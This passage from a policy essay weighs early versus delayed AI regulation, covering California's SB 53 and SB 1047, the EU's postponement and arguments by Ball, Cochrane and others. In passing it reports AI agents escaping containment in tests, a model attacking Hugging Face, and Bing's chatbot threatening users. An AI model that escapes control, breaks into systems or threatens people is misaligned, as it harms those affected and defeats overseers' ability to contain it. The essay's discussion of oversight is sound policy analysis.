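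The Act adopts this idea only in part. Revenue and spending place a company in the large or very large tier only if it is already a frontier developer, which depends on the 10²⁶ threshold. A company that spent $10 billion on AI but kept every model just below that threshold would have no duties under the Act. The safety framework also need only cover a company's frontier models. Both tiers require revenue, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on research and sold nothing would remain in the lowest tier, even if it used powerful agents internally. Congress could close these gaps by making high spending sufficient for coverage and applying the duties to all of a covered company's general-purpose models.

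Company-based rules assume that danger comes from big spenders, and algorithmic progress gradually makes this less true. DeepSeek built R1 cheaply, and a small company that fine-tunes somebody else's published weights may spend far less. New York's legislature tried to address part of this problem in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered some cheaper models trained to imitate a frontier model. For the next few years, the largest companies will probably be the first to reach each dangerous ability. A rule for them would therefore cover each danger when it first appears, but the smaller companies that follow some months later would need a rule based on tested abilities.

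The objection about training techniques is convincing against a fixed numerical threshold, but much less so against early legislation in general. Duties to protect weights, report incidents and tell the truth about risks don't depend on how developers train their models. Lawmakers who wanted to act early could write these duties now and leave the list of who must obey them to an agency that can expand or narrow it. But then an unelected body would decide whom the law covers, and companies would find it harder to plan.

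### Europe's postponement and how to read it

The EU has the longest experience of legislating early, and in July 2026 it delayed a large part of its AI Act. The Digital Omnibus came into force six days before most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. It postponed those duties by sixteen months, and the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year.

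The Commission blamed unfinished technical standards, which set out in detail what a company must do to comply. The European standards bodies had missed their deadlines. Opponents of early legislation can fairly cite this in support of their view, because the EU had decided what companies must achieve before anyone had worked out how to check it. The duties would have taken effect when few people could say what compliance meant.

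Civil-rights groups see the delay as a concession to industry, which had lobbied hard for it. On this reading, the EU enforced too late, after employers and banks had started to rely on the systems, rather than legislating too early. The delay may also weaken the law once it applies. The AI Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change them significantly. A later start therefore leaves more systems outside the rules and gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline.

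Collingridge, who wanted mistakes to stay correctable, might have seen some merit in the delay, because the EU changed its timetable before anyone had been fined for breaching the duties. The amendment that delayed the duties also tightened the Act by adding the ban on nudification apps.

Both readings could be partly right, since standards can be late and lobbyists can take advantage of the delay, but they predict different things for 2027. If the standards arrive and the duties begin in December, the Commission's explanation will look sound. A second postponement after the standards were finished would be strong evidence that dependence and lobbying had made the law hard to enforce. Neither outcome would settle much about frontier AI, because the companies building it are subject to the duties for general-purpose models, which the EU left in force.

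## The argument for waiting until harms are clearer

Opponents of early AI laws can start from the Collingridge dilemma too. Collingridge thought that people who decide about a young technology do not even know the range of possible outcomes. Legislators are among those people, so the case for delay runs:

1. Nobody can foresee the effects of a young technology well.
2. Rules that legislators write in ignorance will often miss the real harms or prevent useful work.
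3. Rules become hard to remove once companies and officials have adapted to them.
4. So legislatures should wait until the harms are clearer.

Supporters of early laws worry that the technology will become entrenched, while opponents worry that the rules will. Both worries can be justified, and the choice then depends on which mistake would be harder to undo. Agreeing that AI's consequences are hard to foresee does little to settle whether to regulate early. The economist Daron Acemoglu wrote that disrupting complex social relations can have "all kinds of unforeseen consequences" and concluded that people urgently need to pay more attention to what AI does to institutions. Another economist, John Cochrane, quotes the passage as an example of the thinking he opposes, in an essay excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*.

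### How a bad rule becomes entrenched

In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), an engineer who writes as "prof serious" explains that a rule made while a technology is immature can limit engineers' design choices, and that engineers then build those limits into infrastructure. Revising the rule may later be much easier than undoing its technical consequences. Suppose a law allowed powerful models to run only in large licensed data centres. Companies would build the centres and stop developing models for small computers. A legislature could repeal the law in a day, but the chips, skills and products needed to run powerful models on small computers would still be missing.

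The engineer also fears a circle in which uncertainty justifies a restriction, and the restriction then prevents the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty.

Established companies can entrench a rule by defending it. In 2018 Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said that a larger company "inherently just has the resources" to follow more rules, while a smaller one might find it harder (Reason, *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!*, 2026). Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made a similar complaint about SB 53 (Fortune, 2025). But SB 53's heavier duties apply only to the largest developers, so most start-ups escape them. The complaint is stronger against a licence that every newcomer would need.

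So far, politicians have found AI rules fairly easy to remove or delay. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within fifteen months of its signing, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties before they began. These examples are weak evidence against the argument for waiting, though, since companies had little time to build anything around either set of rules.

### What Newsom's veto asked for

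SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was much stricter than SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), it would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols before training, to be able to shut a model down, and to have outside auditors check their precautions. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state agency to oversee their developers.

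Casper and colleagues treat the veto as a call for a high standard of evidence, but Newsom's reasons were more mixed. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) he wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. His main objection was that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He argued that this would impose strict standards on a large model's most basic functions while missing smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, which could give the public a false sense of security. He wanted rules informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, but he did not explain what the analysis should measure or what result would satisfy him.

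Newsom had insisted that developers must adopt safety protocols. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found this hard to reconcile with the veto, because the bill's main effect would have been to make companies that spent $100 million on a model write, publish and follow such protocols.

Newsom's distrust of size thresholds has held up well, given DeepSeek's cheaply trained R1 and Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's models. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, also uses a size threshold.

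California kept working on AI risks during the delay. On the day of the veto, the Office of the Governor of California (2024) announced work with outside experts, and Newsom signed a law that expanded the state's assessment of AI threats to critical infrastructure. The experts' report led to SB 53, which Newsom said in his *SB 53 Signing Message* (2025) would strengthen California's ability to "monitor, evaluate, and respond to" serious incidents.

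But SB 53 lost some of its monitoring before it reached his desk. According to the committee, a July 2025 draft would have required developers to report any unauthorised access to model weights and any loss of control that damaged property. It would also have let the state's attorney general update the definition of a large developer, and required yearly outside audits from 2030. By September, legislators had dropped or narrowed all of these provisions. Under the July wording, California could have argued that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach as a loss of control. People who want to wait for evidence had good reason to support keeping those provisions.

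### Dean Ball's test of the case for acting early

Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, argued while SB 1047 was pending that the bill was premature. His essay *The Timing of AI Regulation*, published in Hyperdimensional, lists what someone must believe to think that waiting would be too late. They must believe that models will leap from almost harmless to catastrophic, that the dangerous models will be uncontrolled, and that governments will stay indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months. Ball describes four ways the models could be uncontrolled, any one of which would be enough.

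The evidence since then partly supports him. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, noted in August that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks of each other.

| What someone must believe | Ball's view in 2024 | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models leap from almost harmless to catastrophic | The most believable part | AISI's hacking tests went from a weak network to a hardened one in eight months, but no catastrophe followed |
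| Uncontrolled: the first dangerous models are open | Highly unlikely | The leading models are still closed |
| Uncontrolled: closed developers control their models poorly | Doubtful, since they watch for misuse | Several developers failed to contain agents during tests |
| Uncontrolled: open developers soon match them and publish anyway | Doubtful, since Meta and Mistral would hold back | Mostly Chinese developers publish models about four to seven months behind in hacking |
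| Uncontrolled: a malicious group trains its own | Possible for a state, hard for others | No known case |
| Governments stay indifferent | Very unlikely | California responded within about two months of the Hugging Face breach; Congress passed nothing before the midterms |

Ball thought that holding all the necessary beliefs would "defy reason". Some invented numbers show why the combination is more plausible than it sounds. Suppose a leap has a 50% chance, each of the four ways of losing control has a 20% chance, and governments have a 30% chance of staying indifferent. If these are independent, the chance that at least one of the four ways occurs is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, and the chance of the whole sequence is 0.5 × 0.59 × 0.3, or about 9%. That is high enough to justify cheap precautions against a catastrophe, but it may not justify expensive ones. The events are probably not independent,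 since a sudden leap would leave governments less time to respond.

Ball's confidence in governments depends on how fast they can act when frightened. He cites the pandemic, when the US government took control of much of the economy within weeks, and says it could seize AI companies' computers under the Defense Production Act. But he also writes that when the government feels threatened it "tends to lash out aggressively". This should worry anyone who fears bad rules, because a frightened government will probably write worse rules than a calm one.

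The economist Tyler Cowen draws the opposite lesson, arguing in October 2026 that AI could stay lightly regulated for now because future rules may become excessive, according to EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026). Even if he is right, moderate rules passed now could be useful because legislators would have less reason to start from nothing after a disaster, though they might also expand those rules until they became excessive.

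### Cochrane and the history of false alarms

In July 2026 sixteen Nobel laureates and other economists and AI researchers signed *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab 2026), which called for preparing for AI's economic effects. The economics writer Noah Smith declined to sign because he wanted to know exactly what the actions were (Smith 2026, *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*).

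Cochrane went further in a podcast for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argued that economists who want regulation should first identify a market failure, a case where free exchange produces a bad result. They should then show that a rule would fix it and consider how the rule might fail. He sees no need to act until job losses appear, because governments can respond to problems as they occur. The policy analyst Adam Thierer calls a similar default "permissionless innovation". He would let people try new technologies freely unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm.

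Aviation is one of Cochrane's examples. Early aeroplanes were dangerous, but no regulator told Orville Wright how to design his, and people solved the safety problems as they met them. Congress did not pass a federal air safety law until 1926, 23 years after the Wrights' first flight. A crash in 1910 was obvious and killed few people, so the example fits harms that are visible and limited, but it is a poor guide to a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or to agents that break into a computer system without anyone noticing for weeks.

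His other examples are alarms he thinks were false or overdone. People predicted that overpopulation and scarce resources would bring disaster, and vague fears held back nuclear power and genetically modified crops for a generation. Casper and colleagues cite tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, where the alarm was right and delay did damage. Each side has chosen cases that suit it, and neither has counted how often early warnings about technologies turn out to be correct. These examples therefore do not show whether governments more often act on false alarms or delay on real ones.

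Cochrane's test of market failure gives different results for different harms. The owners of Hugging Face and of Australia's Medicare website bore costs from experiments they had no part in, which is a textbook market failure. Job losses caused by better products are much harder to describe as a market failure.

Cochrane is most convincing about licences. He argues that a regulator that had to approve each model before release would soon start checking what the model says about disputed elections and other sensitive subjects, and would use the licence to censor it. That danger is real for a system that spreads information to hundreds of millions of people, but it hardly arises if a law only requires a company to report that its agents have broken into someone's computer.

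### Waiting as a policy and simply not acting

Waiting differs from doing nothing if somebody is watching for harm, has the power to act on what they find, and has some idea of what would make them act. Prof serious comes closest to meeting these conditions. The essay proposes an "observatory" with technical staff, access to data, reports of incidents and near misses, and a way for affected people to raise problems. It would have a direct route to bodies that could quickly order changes to a system or restrict a particular use. Evidence from tests and near misses would be enough to act on, without waiting for people to get hurt.

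Anton Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, also recommended building institutions before passing binding rules, for political reasons. Warnings about dangers that do not arrive make officials doubt later, better-founded ones. He thought this had already happened with AI and pathogens, where advocates relied on a risk that early evidence then suggested was limited. Rules against future harms also impose burdens immediately, while their benefits go unnoticed, which helps opponents organise. By contrast, government institutes that test AI had gained expertise while making few enemies. Leicht admitted that his case is weaker if AI abilities improve suddenly without warning. The containment failures of 2026 were the kind of warnings he expected, and the political response to them was still divided.

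An economic model by Joshua Gans (2024) gives conditional support for letting AI spread in the meantime. If regulators learn about harms only from real use, faster adoption is generally better because problems surface sooner. The case is stronger if society can reverse the adoption. But the conditions that favour speed are missing where regulators do not see the harm or cannot reverse its cause. Australian officials learned of the Medicare breach about three months late, and nobody can withdraw published weights.

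President Trump turned part of the case for delay into policy in December 2025, after attempts to pass a moratorium on state AI laws through Congress had failed, according to the California State Senate's *Trump's AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates*. In his executive order, printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he described the country as "in the earliest days of this technological revolution" and used this as a reason why companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome rules.

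The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to list the "onerous" ones. It did not itself cancel any state law. States with listed laws would lose access to some federal broadband money, and agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. Trump also asked for a proposal to Congress that would override conflicting state laws, except otherwise lawful ones on child safety or states' own use of AI.

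The order does badly as a policy of waiting because it stops some governments from acting without making another responsible for watching for harms. The closest it comes is instructing the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state rules. In February 2026 the White House sent Utah's legislators a warning letter that derailed an AI transparency bill, according to a news report reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2026). A government waiting for evidence would have had more reason to copy that bill than to oppose it.

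### Whether tobacco is a good comparison

Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for evidence with the tobacco industry's. They describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which an industry funds research that casts doubt on a risk and then argues that the science is too uncertain to justify rules. S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

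Their argument rests only partly on bad motives. They point out that companies control much of the evidence, and that some harms are hard to measure. Others have no precedent, as when the space shuttle Challenger was destroyed on its tenth flight, after nine successful ones had made its engineers less attentive to warnings. Companies may also avoid writing dangers down, because lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a fault can lose a court case. Waiting for evidence may then mean waiting for documents that companies have a reason not to create.

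Their remedy depends on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition labeling requirement is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these rules produce the evidence. They list fifteen measures, including registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and documenting how to shut a system down. In February 2025 they judged that the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

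AI companies most resemble tobacco companies in their control of evidence. Microsoft never published an explanation of why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, and OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for weeks before it told anyone in Australia. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen signatories of a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they do not make its argument wrong.

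In other respects the comparison is poor. The science on smoking was already much firmer, and cigarette labels deprived smokers of nothing useful, whereas a bad AI rule could hold back medicine or science. Tobacco companies also denied the danger, while AI companies publicize it. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes politicians reacting to "dire warnings from industry". These warnings don't show that companies want effective rules, since a company can warn about AI in general and still lobby against a particular duty. But they do mean that Casper and colleagues need evidence of specific lobbying, because the resemblance to tobacco isn't enough.

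### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed anyone's mind

Newsom's position changed the most. On 18 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face breach, he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order gave experts two months to produce a guide to stronger laws, which might include independent safety plans or a "kill switch" to shut models down in an emergency (Papp 2026, *California Gov. Newsom issues executive order to rein in AI*). It did not yet require such a switch (CBS News 2026, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). In early December he was planning another order so that agencies could prepare to carry out AI safety laws before the legislature passed them (Wolffe 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed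 up new AI*).

His defenders could call this consistent with his promise not to wait for a catastrophe. But he had never said what evidence would be enough, so nobody can check whether the incidents met his standard or whether politics changed it. Papp notes that Democrats with presidential ambitions were among the loudest supporters of stricter rules that month.

The summer's events are also a poor argument for the kill switch, because OpenAI could already deactivate the model that attacked Hugging Face but was slow to notice the attack. Better detection would have helped more than another way to shut the model down.

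Opponents of regulation mostly kept their position. Roll Call reported in September that Trump had called the danger a "hoax" and that House Speaker Mike Johnson had said companies could regulate themselves. Trump added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. That would meet one condition for waiting, the power to act later, but he did not say what would lead him to use it. At the end of September, the Cato Institute published Schlott's *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* (2026).

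None of the main arguments for delay included a threshold, set in advance, for when to regulate. Ball wanted the potential for catastrophe "more clearly demonstrated", and Cochrane wanted to see job losses in the data, but neither said how much would be enough. Without a threshold, supporters of regulation can treat every incident as proof that it is needed, while opponents can treat the same incident as another problem that someone fixed in time.

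### Where the two sides agree

Both sides want governments to know more, except for those who would leave the matter to companies. Prof serious's observatory and Casper and colleagues' fifteen measures include incident reports and government expertise, which Leicht's institutes would also supply. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the EU's duty to report serious incidents protects regulators against dangers they could not otherwise know about. California has also added a framework for independent safety assessments through SB 813, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

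Cochrane is a partial exception. He doubts that governments should pay for more research on AI's economic effects, because economists already produce plenty and are bad at predicting what new technologies will do. But his objection to forecasts doesn't apply to reports of break-ins, which record past events.

The engineer who wants to wait would go further on near misses than California's SB 53 does. The observatory would receive reports of agents that escaped and did no damage, which SB 53 mostly leaves out, and could have a particular use stopped within days. Casper and colleagues would add legal duties to produce the records, because an observatory would otherwise depend on what companies chose to share.

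The remaining dispute is mainly over whether developers should need permission before a release, but the two sides could at least agree on what would trigger stricter rules. A legislature might require reports now and outside audits for any developer whose agents escape twice in a year. Supporters of early laws would get a rule that tightens without a new vote, and opponents would know that it tightens only after something has gone wrong. Because developers would have a reason to hide escapes, the trigger would work only if someone outside the company could check for them.
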